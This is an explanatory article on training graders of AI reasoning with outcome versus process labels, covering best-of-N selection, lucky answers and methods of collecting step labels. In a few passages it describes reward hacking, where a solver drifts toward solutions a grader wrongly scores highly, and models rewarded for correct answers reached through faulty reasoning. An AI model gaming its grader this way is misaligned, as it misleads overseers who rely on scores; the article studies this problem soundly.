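# Outcome and process supervision for training graders of AI reasoning

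## What a grader of reasoning is and what its training labels say

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of training a grader, an AI model that judges whether a piece of reasoning is sound. Under outcome supervision, the grader learns from labels that mark each solution's final answer as correct or incorrect. Under process supervision, it learns from labels on the individual steps. The grader reads a problem and some worked reasoning, then returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the work is to be correct. The reasoning usually comes from another language model, the solver, which writes out its steps before giving an answer. Researchers also call the grader a verifier, a reward model or a judge, and the solver a generator or a policy.

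A grader differs from an answer checker, which is a short program that compares the solver's final answer with a stored reference answer or runs the solver's code against tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes two limits of checkers. They work only where somebody already has the reference answer or the tests, and most of them give a single verdict at the end, which does little to show where a long solution went wrong. A grader needs no reference answer once it has been trained, so developers can run it on problems that nobody has solved yet. But a grader is a trained model and makes mistakes, and which mistakes it makes depends a good deal on the labels it learned from.

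### Choosing solutions and supplying reward

The simpler use of a grader is selection. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a solver given the same problem a hundred times will write many different solutions, some right and some wrong. In best-of-N, the grader scores N sampled solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, mostly used N = 100. With one of their smaller models, accuracy rose until about 400 samples and then started to drop. They attributed the drop to the search eventually finding wrong solutions that the grader scores highly.

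Weighted voting gives some protection against that. It adds up the grader's scores for each distinct final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, use a rule that amounts to

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_{i:\ \mathrm{ans}(y_i)=f} s_i$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the sampled solutions, $\mathrm{ans}(y_i)$ is the final answer of solution $i$, and $s_i$ is its score. They then return the highest-scoring solution among those that end in $f^*$. Suppose one solution ends in 14 and scores 0.9, while three others end in 12 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Best-of-N returns 14. Weighted voting returns 12, because 1.5 beats 0.9. (If every score were 1, this would be plain majority voting.) The method needs some way to tell when two answers are the same, which is trivial for whole numbers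 and much less so for a written argument.

The other main use of a grader is training the solver. The solver attempts problems, the grader scores the attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the solver so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Unlike selection, training changes the solver, and can change it towards whatever the grader wrongly scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues list filtering training data as a further use, though one can also see it as selection in which the chosen attempts go into a dataset instead of to a user.

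### One solution, marked both ways

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind give an example that shows how much the two kinds of label can differ. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The solver has to find how many masks he uses every 2 days, and the right answer is 12. In the first step, the solver correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. In the second, it writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 times 2 is 12, which it gives as the final answer.

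| Line of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

An outcome label marks only the final answer. A program can produce it by comparing 12 with the reference answer, and Uesato and colleagues then copy that label onto every line. For process labels, they gave human annotators the problem, a reference solution and the solver's attempt, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counts as a major mistake if it states something false, or if nobody could get from there to the right solution without undoing it. Lines before the first major mistake get "correct", and that line and all later ones get "incorrect". Because the process label means "correct so far", the last line gets "incorrect" in the right-hand column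 even though 12 is the right number.

The step fails because it states something false, even though the solver could still reach the right answer. One could argue that the solver only worded the step badly, since the multiplication is right and two days is the period the question asks about. A more lenient rule would pass it. So a process label depends on the instructions the annotators received, unlike a label made by comparing two integers. The example is also extreme, because Uesato and colleagues picked it for how bad it is.

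Lucky answers, however, are common enough to matter. A lucky answer is a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning (called a "false positive" in papers), and the trace error rate is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. The solver that produced the Tyrion solution was rewarded in training only for correct final answers, and raters put its trace error rate at about a fifth.

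Outcome and process labels also differ on solutions with wrong answers. In another problem from the same paper, a bird flies south for 10 hours at 30 miles per hour, north for 2 hours at 18, and south again for 5 hours at 22, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. The solver correctly calculates the three distances as 300, 36 and 110 miles, but then adds them all to get 446 instead of subtracting the northward leg to get 374. Under outcome labels, every line of this solution counts as incorrect, including the three correct multiplications, while process labels turn negative only at the addition.

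*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of label by how much information they provide. If a solution is correct, both labels indicate that every step is fine. If it is incorrect, both indicate that there is a mistake somewhere, and the process label also gives its location. Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped labelling at the first mistake, partly to keep this comparison simple. The comparison holds as long as a correct final answer means that every step is correct. When a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the outcome label marks a bad solution as good.

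A grader can learn about individual steps from outcome labels because it trains on many solutions to each problem. Uesato and colleagues used 96 per problem. The bird's three multiplications will turn up both in solutions that succeed and in solutions that fail, while the bad addition will turn up almost only in failures. After enough examples, the grader's score at a given line approximates the probability that a solution that begins this way will reach the right answer. A grader trained on process labels instead learns to estimate the probability that there has been no mistake yet. A true but useless step can score well on the second measure and badly on the first. If a certain kind of bad step regularly accompanies right answers, outcome labels teach the grader to score it highly, and more data of the same sort will not fix this.

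### Three kinds of grader, and a muddle about names

An outcome grader, or outcome reward model (ORM), is trained on outcome labels, and a process grader, or process reward model (PRM), is trained on process labels. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) added a mixed grader, the OPRM, trained on both kinds of data at once so that it judges each intermediate step and whether the final answer is right.

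These definitions classify graders by their training labels. Other authors, such as Liu and colleagues, classify them by output, so that an ORM scores a whole response and a PRM scores each step. The two conventions usually classify a model the same way. An exception is the grader that Cobbe and colleagues trained on final answers alone, which by default gives a score after every token (a word or piece of a word).

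A more recent grader is harder to classify. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) built a generative grader, meaning one that writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. The verdict consists of a mark of valid or invalid for each step, followed by a prediction of whether the whole solution is correct. During training, the grader earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and the step marks don't directly affect the reward. The step marks still improved. A small model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. Fan and colleagues call the result a PRM, but anyone who wants to know which kind of supervision produced it should probably classify it by its labels, as an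 outcome grader that also reports on steps.

### Training the grader is not rewarding the solver

The phrase "process supervision" can refer to the training of either the grader or the solver. It can describe the labels the grader learned from, or the feedback the solver gets if someone then trains it. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, is concerned with the solver's feedback. It uses "outcome reward" for one number given to the solver's whole attempt and "process reward" for a number given to each step.

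Lightman and colleagues study only the first question. They say that supervision in their paper means supervision of the grader, and that they did not try to improve the solver by reinforcement learning. They kept the solver fixed and judged each grader by how often its best-of-N choice had the right final answer. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), instead describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and lists as a safety benefit that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. Training a solver against such a grader may well have that effect, but the experiments did not test it.

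Uesato and colleagues did train solvers, and their set-up shows that the two choices can be made separately. They used expert iteration, a loop in which the solver writes many candidates, a rule picks which to keep, and the solver learns to imitate those. One version has no grader, and the rule keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. In another, an outcome grader scores 96 complete solutions and the rule keeps the best one. In a third, a process grader scores 96 candidates for each step, and the solver continues from the best one.

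Either kind of grader can supply either kind of reward. Lightman and colleagues multiply a process grader's step scores into one number for the whole solution, which a developer could give a solver as an outcome reward. An outcome grader that scores the solution after every line could supply process rewards. So evidence that process labels produce better graders doesn't show that developers should reward solvers for each step. In a survey of later work, Liu and colleagues find the advantage of process graders less clear in reinforcement learning than in selection.

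### Where the question came from

Graders trained on outcome labels became prominent through the work of Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI in 2021. They had collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and found that even very large models kept failing on them, because one early mistake ruins the rest of a solution. Adding a grader let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The problems came with answers, so nobody had to read the solutions to label them. The paper mentions in passing that some solutions would reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and so be labeled correct in the training data.

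In *The spectrum* (April 2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that it is better to supervise process than outcomes, for two reasons. First, outcome data is expensive or impossible to get for many of the tasks where people most need help, such as forecasts over decades, public policy or research on AI safety. Second, a system optimised for a measured outcome will eventually have an incentive to game the measurement. Their example of relying on process was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts. "Process" here covers more than labels on lines of arithmetic, since it includes designing whole systems out of parts that people can understand. Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that training end to end on results can almost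 always do better on any single metric.

Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K and found similar rates of wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues also compared them, using harder competition problems and about 800,000 human step labels, and found that process supervision did much better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still described the field as largely dominated by graders that judge only final answers.

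Both studies used problems with known answers. The choice of label matters more for safety cases, because nobody has known answers for them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what grading can look like in this situation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the AI developer Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

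## Deciding whether the conclusion or the reasoning has to be right

Before collecting labels, developers need to decide whether a high score from the grader should mean that the conclusion is probably right or that the reasoning is sound. The choice hardly matters for easy arithmetic, because a solution with the right number nearly always has the right working too. On harder material, right conclusions are more often reached through flawed reasoning, so a grader that learned to judge only one will mislead a user who needs the other.

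As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks that have "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" and process feedback for the rest. They don't define "reliable" or "complete", but one can read them as separate tests. On this reading, a metric is reliable if it rarely passes a wrong answer or fails a right one, and complete if it covers everything the user cares about. For example, an answer key full of misprints is unreliable, and even one without errors is incomplete if the user also needs to follow the working.

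### A calculation, a tutoring answer and a risk judgment

Suppose someone asks for the prime factors of 8,633 and the solver returns 89 and 97. Multiplying them takes a few seconds and confirms the answer, since both are small enough to recognise as prime. This check is reliable, and it is also complete because a person who only wants the factors has no reason to care how the solver found them. Outcome labels are fine here, and producing them takes almost no effort.

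The reasoning has to be right in a worked solution for a pupil, because the pupil needs the steps at least as much as the answer. The solution that reached 12 face masks by way of "2 days in a day" would be no use in a classroom. The reasoning also matters when marking a pupil's own work. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, give the example of a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and there are negatives, so the answer must be −3. That answer is correct, but the same reasoning would give a negative answer for (−5) − (−8), which is 3.

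Imran and Bulathwela studied 20,964 real responses from Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Expert raters had marked 343 of them as correct answers with flawed reasoning, and 71% of those came from two questions. In both, a common mistake happens to give the right number for the values the question's author chose. Changing the values so that known mistakes give wrong answers can therefore sometimes repair an outcome check, but only for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

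The outcome is a poor measure of a risk judgment. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the year after a model's release at 0.1%, when the true figure is 10%. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% under the developer's figure and 90% under the true one, so seeing such a year should shift the odds between the two figures by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. The outcome also comes too late to help with the decision about release.

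A verdict on the conclusion would also be incomplete, because how long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason may not hold for the next model, and a label of "correct" would leave it out. Under the rule, risk judgments should therefore get process feedback.

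Even when a task calls for process feedback, there may be no one who can supply it. Uesato and colleagues cite computer chip layouts, which engineers can optimise for power consumption and area without understanding why a layout works. Process feedback on the same task would require detailed expert knowledge of chip design. A task can lack both a good outcome measure and people who can reliably judge the steps, and many risk judgments are probably like this.

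### What checking conclusions misses

Checking only the conclusion misses every lucky answer, where flawed reasoning reaches a correct conclusion. This matters more if lucky answers are common, and several teams have audited solutions with correct conclusions by hand to see how many were lucky.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported an early audit of Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. They read its solutions to 100 questions from MATH, a set of school and competition problems, taking 20 from each of the five difficulty levels. Under 5% of the correct answers at the easiest level rested on incorrect or incomplete reasoning, compared with 30% at the hardest level.

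Suppose a team gathers 30 solutions with correct answers at the hardest level and labels them by their answers alone. About 9 of them (30 × 0.3) will be labeled "correct" despite faulty reasoning. Those labels are accurate if the grader only has to judge conclusions, but if it has to judge reasoning, they train it to approve faulty arguments. At the easiest level, one or none of 30 solutions with correct answers would have faulty reasoning.

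The 30% figure is uncertain. All the exact rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the auditors had 20 correct answers per level and found 6 lucky ones at the top level. A 95% interval for 6 out of 20 runs from about 15% to 52%. However, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same trend in a much larger audit, in which experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in 3,400 solutions, half of which had correct final answers.

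| Problems | Minerva (2022) | Twelve open models (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | – | 3.5% |
| MATH, level 1 | under 5% | – |
| MATH, level 2 | 10% | – |
| MATH, level 3 | under 5% | – |
| MATH, level 4 | 15% | – |
| MATH, level 5 | 30% | – |
| MATH, all levels | 8% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | – | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | – | 51.8% |

*Share of correct final answers with faulty reasoning.*

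On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions labeled "correct" contained a mistake. That share probably depends on how hard the problem is for the solver. Minerva's auditors also looked at problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, and they judged about 30% of those successes to be lucky. This is a problem for anyone training a grader on many attempts per problem, because the few positive examples from the hardest problems are the less reliable ones.

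Newer models do better, but they still sometimes give correct answers with faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

Most of those false steps did little damage. Eight were in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side claims, and seven were calculation slips that left the requested answer unchanged. In only two solutions did the argument fail to support its conclusion. So "faulty reasoning" describes 16% of the correct answers if it means that some statement is false, and about 1% if it means that the argument doesn't support its conclusion. Anyone who requires the reasoning to be right must also choose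 between these meanings. Any false statement is a defect in a lesson, but for a risk judgment it seems more useful to ask whether the conclusion would still hold without the false step.

The damaging kind is commoner in weaker models. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 faults in correct-answer solutions by a small model that had trained on outcome rewards:

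- 34 applied an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero
- 22 used an invalid method that worked for those particular numbers
- 21 inferred a general rule from a few cases
- 21 were "miracle steps", where the right expression appears with no derivation
- 18 made an unproven assumption that turned out to hold
- 15 were errors that made no difference to the answer

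Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A grader that has learned to approve this method will also approve turning 36/64 into 3/4, when the answer is 9/16. Logical fallacies and guessing made up most of the errors in the olympiad solutions that people annotated for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025).

A checker can score well overall and still miss flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a checker that only compares final answers would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on their physics solutions (the average of its success rates on faulty and clean solutions, where chance is 0.5). It would catch none of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

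Giving the reference answer to a grader that reads the steps doesn't solve the problem either. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors with and without it. Knowing the answer raised detection by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On flawed solutions with correct answers, detection changed by −8 points (interval −20 to +3), which shows no sign of a benefit. They then gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were correct. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had earlier found the exact faulty step without a reference answer, it now passed the solution.

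### What checking steps misses

A grader that checks steps can only judge what the solver wrote down, and its training depends on what human labellers could recognise as right. Both limits let bad arguments through, and the labellers' limits also cause the grader to reject good ones.

An argument can omit something important while every sentence in it is true. A safety case, for example, could correctly dismiss three hazards and never mention a fourth. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked models to choose the better of two replies to a request for short advertisements. Human experts preferred the second reply for four reasons, including that the first left out the product's name and broke the 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second reply, but because it described its advertisements as under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled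 its options clearly. These remarks are mostly accurate descriptions, and a check that looked only for false statements might well pass them, but they include none of the experts' four reasons. Even the best models in the study recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

Labelling instructions can cover some omissions. Annotators for *ProcessBench* could mark a step as wrong if it lacked a crucial condition or justification, whereas Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error. Either way, someone has to notice the omission, and step labels have no natural place to record a missing consideration that doesn't belong to any particular step.

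False starting assumptions cause a related problem. A solver who takes x to be 2 when it should be 3 can do all the later algebra correctly. Asking annotators for the earliest error works when the assumption is visibly wrong, but some assumptions look reasonable or have no settled value. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on material fatigue because its answer depends on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. Two valid derivations could reach different answers, and reading the steps would not show which to believe. An argument that an AI model is safe could also reach a wrong conclusion through valid steps if it assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in testing.

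Step checking also rejects sound work, particularly when the work is unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues found that even expert annotators hesitated on olympiad problems when they didn't know the right approach. Giving them reference solutions helped, but could plausibly make correct solutions that took a different route look more suspicious than they should. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. A dataset filtered this way will under-represent the cases that experts find hard to judge.

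Trained graders show the same weakness. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader trained on the step labels from Lightman and colleagues wrongly found an error in 4.7% of fully sound solutions on GSM8K and in 13.9% on Omni-MATH. The Omni-MATH problems are both harder and less familiar, so one can't separate the two causes. Without the answer, the eight models in the physics study flagged about a third of the clean solutions on average, ranging from 4% for Claude Fable 5 to 92% for a small DeepSeek model.

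False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Imran and Bulathwela found that Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the pupils' answers that were correct but had flawed reasoning, compared with 57% for a small model they had trained for the task. But such answers made up under 2% of the total, so even Gemini raised about four false alarms for every real case it caught, and a teacher would have to read all of them.

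Finally, the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the computation happens inside the network and that the text need not represent it. Mang and colleagues had their small model answer competition problems without working, then looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had contained a miracle step. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers and could jump to them when a derivation failed.

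A reader who only needs a valid proof can ignore whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer, since the proof is valid either way. But the question matters for predicting how the model will do on the next problem, because good steps written around a remembered answer are weak evidence of how it will do when it has never seen the answer.

### Why a two-way verdict teaches little about reasoning

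Graders can be right for the wrong reasons too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied generative graders that read two responses, write a critique and then pick the better one. In one example, a grader compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

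On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in words, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter grader's. Gemini picked the right response about 82% of the time, so about 21% of all its verdicts were correct but had a flawed critique.

Wang and colleagues had a language model extract the main points of the human's and the grader's critiques and measure their overlap, and they counted a critique with low overlap as "flawed". A good reason that the human didn't mention would therefore count against the grader. When the researchers judged 49 critiques by hand, the method's results matched their judgments on 45. Errors at that rate could explain part of the 26% but hardly all of it, though the sample is small.

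The number of possible verdicts probably explains much of the rest. Suppose that a grader either reasons soundly and gets the right verdict, or guesses evenly among $k$ options. A guess is wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right. If the overall accuracy is $a$, the share of correct verdicts that come from guessing is

$$\frac{1-a}{a\,(k-1)}$$

With two options and 82% accuracy, the estimated share of correct answers reached through unsound reasoning is 0.18/0.82, or 22%, close to the 26% measured for Gemini. The formula is only a rough guide, because its estimate is about ten points too low for Claude and ten too high for the small grader. With 1,000 possible answers, as in a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the share falls to 0.02% at the same accuracy. A correct answer is then good evidence of sound reasoning, provided the solver is guessing evenly among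 the options.

Lucky answers occur in mathematics because solvers don't guess evenly. Sixty-four random guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the right one only 6.4% of the time, far below the 33% or more that Mang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues report that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on a 500-problem sample of MATH, but the experts for *ProcessBench* had found faulty reasoning behind 18.8% of correct answers on MATH. Stronger solvers explain some of the difference. The method may also explain some, since Wang and colleagues had Gemini compare each solution with a reference solution, and models tend to overlook errors when the answer is right. Imran and Bulathwela found that Gemini 3 Flash detected errors in 93.5% of flawed competition solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right ones.

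A grader that guesses which of two responses is better will be right about half the time, and training that checks only the verdict will then also reward whatever critique it wrote before guessing. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) report the same problem with a medical model whose reinforcement learning stage used only multiple-choice questions. The model could choose the right answer through illogical or factually incorrect reasoning and still be rewarded. Developers of mathematics models often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them to require a written answer. Neither option is available when a grader compares two responses, because its task is to choose between them.

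Wang and colleagues gave extra reward when a correct verdict came with a critique that matched the human one. This raised a 7-billion-parameter grader's average accuracy across seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%. The version with the extra reward also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a version trained on verdicts alone, which often used words like "comprehensive" and "clear".

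A critique got no credit when its verdict was wrong, because a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique. So a two-way label is informative when the grader's verdict is wrong and much less informative when it is right. The verdict on a safety case also has only two options, "safe enough" and "not safe enough", and for most safety cases nobody knows which is correct. A team training a grader of safety cases will therefore have to get most of its training signal from labels on the grader's reasons.

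## Collecting the labels

The cheapest way to label a solution is to compare its final answer with an answer key, and the most expensive is to pay people to read it line by line. Two newer methods produce step labels without human readers. One samples many endings for a partial solution and counts how many reach the right answer, and the other uses an AI model to label the steps. Each method produces its own errors, and a grader trained on the labels will learn some of them.

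### Checking final answers

The answer checker that produces outcome labels can be very simple. Uesato and colleagues only had to compare strings, because every answer in GSM8K is a whole number. The only human work is writing the answer key, which by their count takes 1 to 4 tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a worked solution. Once the key exists, producing more labels takes only the computing time to generate more solutions. Lightman and colleagues used 100 solutions per problem to train their outcome grader.

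The program sometimes marks a correct solution as wrong, for example because it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different numbers. Lightman and colleagues meant to show their human labellers mostly solutions with wrong answers, but these grading errors let some correct ones through.

The program also approves faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this happens in a widely used dataset of solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The dataset's compilers had checked only the final answers. The paper's grader checked each of 674,000 mathematical entries eight times and flagged the 53,700 in which at least six checks found an error. Experts then read 50 of the flagged entries and confirmed errors in 44. By that estimate, about 7% of the entries contain faulty reasoning, or more if the grader missed some. In 19 of the 44, the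 solution had altered the problem or added a condition that wasn't there.

### Paying people to mark steps

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected to compare outcome and process supervision. Labellers read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward, and any other step is negative. Elsewhere the researchers describe neutral slightly differently, as the mark for ambiguous steps, such as one that is technically valid but subtly misleading. They waited until they scored solutions to decide whether a neutral step should count as a pass.

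In the first format, labellers judged several candidates for each next step, wrote their own if all were bad, and continued from a good one. The format failed because many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress, and it supplied only about 5% of the labels. For the rest, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they marked negative.

Stopping at the first error saves time and avoids having to decide whether a valid deduction from a false line counts as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as its reason for using only the position of the first error. Uesato and colleagues mark all later steps incorrect, while PRM800K leaves them unlabeled.

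| | PRM800K (OpenAI) | GSM8K step labels (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark steps positive, neutral or negative, up to the first negative | Find the first major mistake |
| Help for annotators | Correct final answer | Full reference solution |
| Entry test | At least 75% agreement with researchers' labels on 30 questions | At least 3 of 4 solutions right |
| Later checks | 10 to 20 known problems in each of ten rounds | Second annotator on 20% of problems |
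| Final size | About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions | 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions |

Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions so that labellers wouldn't favour one route to the answer, a risk that the DeepMind team accepted.

Both teams had trouble finding people who could do the work. Only 21 of DeepMind's 91 candidates passed the entry test. DeepMind later dropped four of the 21 because they agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, which removed about 20% of the data. OpenAI collected nearly 1.09 million labels and set aside roughly a quarter, either because they came from quality checks or because the labeller couldn't complete the task.

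*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) argues that the 75% threshold in the OpenAI entry test means up to a quarter of the final labels could be wrong. That seems too pessimistic, because the threshold was a minimum, many labellers presumably did better, and later checks removed people whose work had slipped. The real error rate can't be worked out from the threshold alone.

In DeepMind's training data, two annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, although the researchers had already removed the annotators who disagreed most. To measure how often solvers reason badly, the researchers used a separate set of solutions, all with correct final answers. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning in those solutions was sound.

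Much of that 87% agreement could be chance, because most of these solutions were fine and two people who rarely object will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.915 on the training data but only 0.34 on the correct-answer solutions. For one solver, both annotators found a mistake in 4.8% of its correct-answer solutions and at least one did in 18.0%, so only one annotator objected to nearly three-quarters of the solutions that drew any objection. Uesato and colleagues suggest that solutions with wrong answers usually contain a clear-cut mistake, whereas the flaws in solutions with right answers are subtler. Some objections were also unreasonable. For example, one annotator rejected a solution for having a blank line before the answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

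This is awkward for process supervision, since lucky answers are where human step labels should add the most to an answer check.

### Sampling continuations from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to get step labels out of an answer key. They define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step $s_i$, a model called the completer takes the solution up to and including that step and writes $N$ different endings. A program then checks the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ against the correct answer $a^*$. The hard label is

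$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the soft label is the share of endings that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

If three of eight endings reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. With $N = 8$, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched 86% of the hand labels at $N = 4$.

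The method needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution requires 80 endings. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM that reduces the computing by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a step in the middle of a solution with a wrong answer. If any ending from that step reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. A 16-step solution then needs tests at four steps instead of 16. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels steps without repeated endings, using pointwise mutual information, a statistical measure of how strongly two things go together.

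A more serious problem is that the label depends on what the completer does next. Suppose a step on a hard problem is correct, but the completer goes on to solve the problem only 2% of the time. All eight endings fail with probability

$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

so the correct step gets marked wrong 85% of the time. On an easier problem, where half of the endings succeed, the same mistake happens 0.4% of the time. One such mistake can also cost several good labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba removed every step after the first one marked wrong, so a false alarm at step 1 throws away the rest of the solution.

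The opposite error occurs when the completer repairs a mistake. If it corrects a wrong step in 10% of its endings, the probability that at least one of eight endings succeeds, and the step is marked right, is $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls both errors "policy-dependent" noise because they depend on which model writes the endings.

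More endings reduce the first error and increase the second:

| | 8 endings | 32 endings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step, 2% success: marked wrong | 85% | 52% |
| Wrong step, 10% success: marked right | 57% | 97% |

This probably explains why Wang and colleagues found that hard labels became less accurate with more than four endings, which they attributed to false positives. Their soft labels got closer to the human labels as $N$ grew. But soft labels would fail in this example too, because the wrong step leads to the right answer five times as often as the correct step does. No threshold on the success rate can accept the correct step and reject the wrong one.

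A stronger completer helps, at least up to a point. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger models, and markedly worse ones when they removed the questions under test from the completer's training data. The method therefore works best on problems the completer was trained on, which makes it less useful for labelling new ones. A stronger completer is presumably also better at repairing mistakes, so it could make the second error more common.

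Researchers have reached different conclusions about steps from which only one or two endings succeed. The Qwen team tried a range of thresholds and got the best graders by counting a step as correct if any ending succeeded. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies graders that handle images as well as text, found that steps labeled correct despite very low success rates behave like wrong steps with flipped labels and harm training. Both results make sense if these steps are a mixture of correct steps on hard problems and mistakes that the completer repaired. Giving them all the same label would then mislabel some of them, so leaving them out may be better.

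### Asking an AI model to mark the steps

An AI annotator reads a solution and judges each step directly, much as a human labeller would. It doesn't have to finish the problem, so it is more likely to recognise a correct step on a hard problem. But a model that can't solve a problem may also misjudge the steps.

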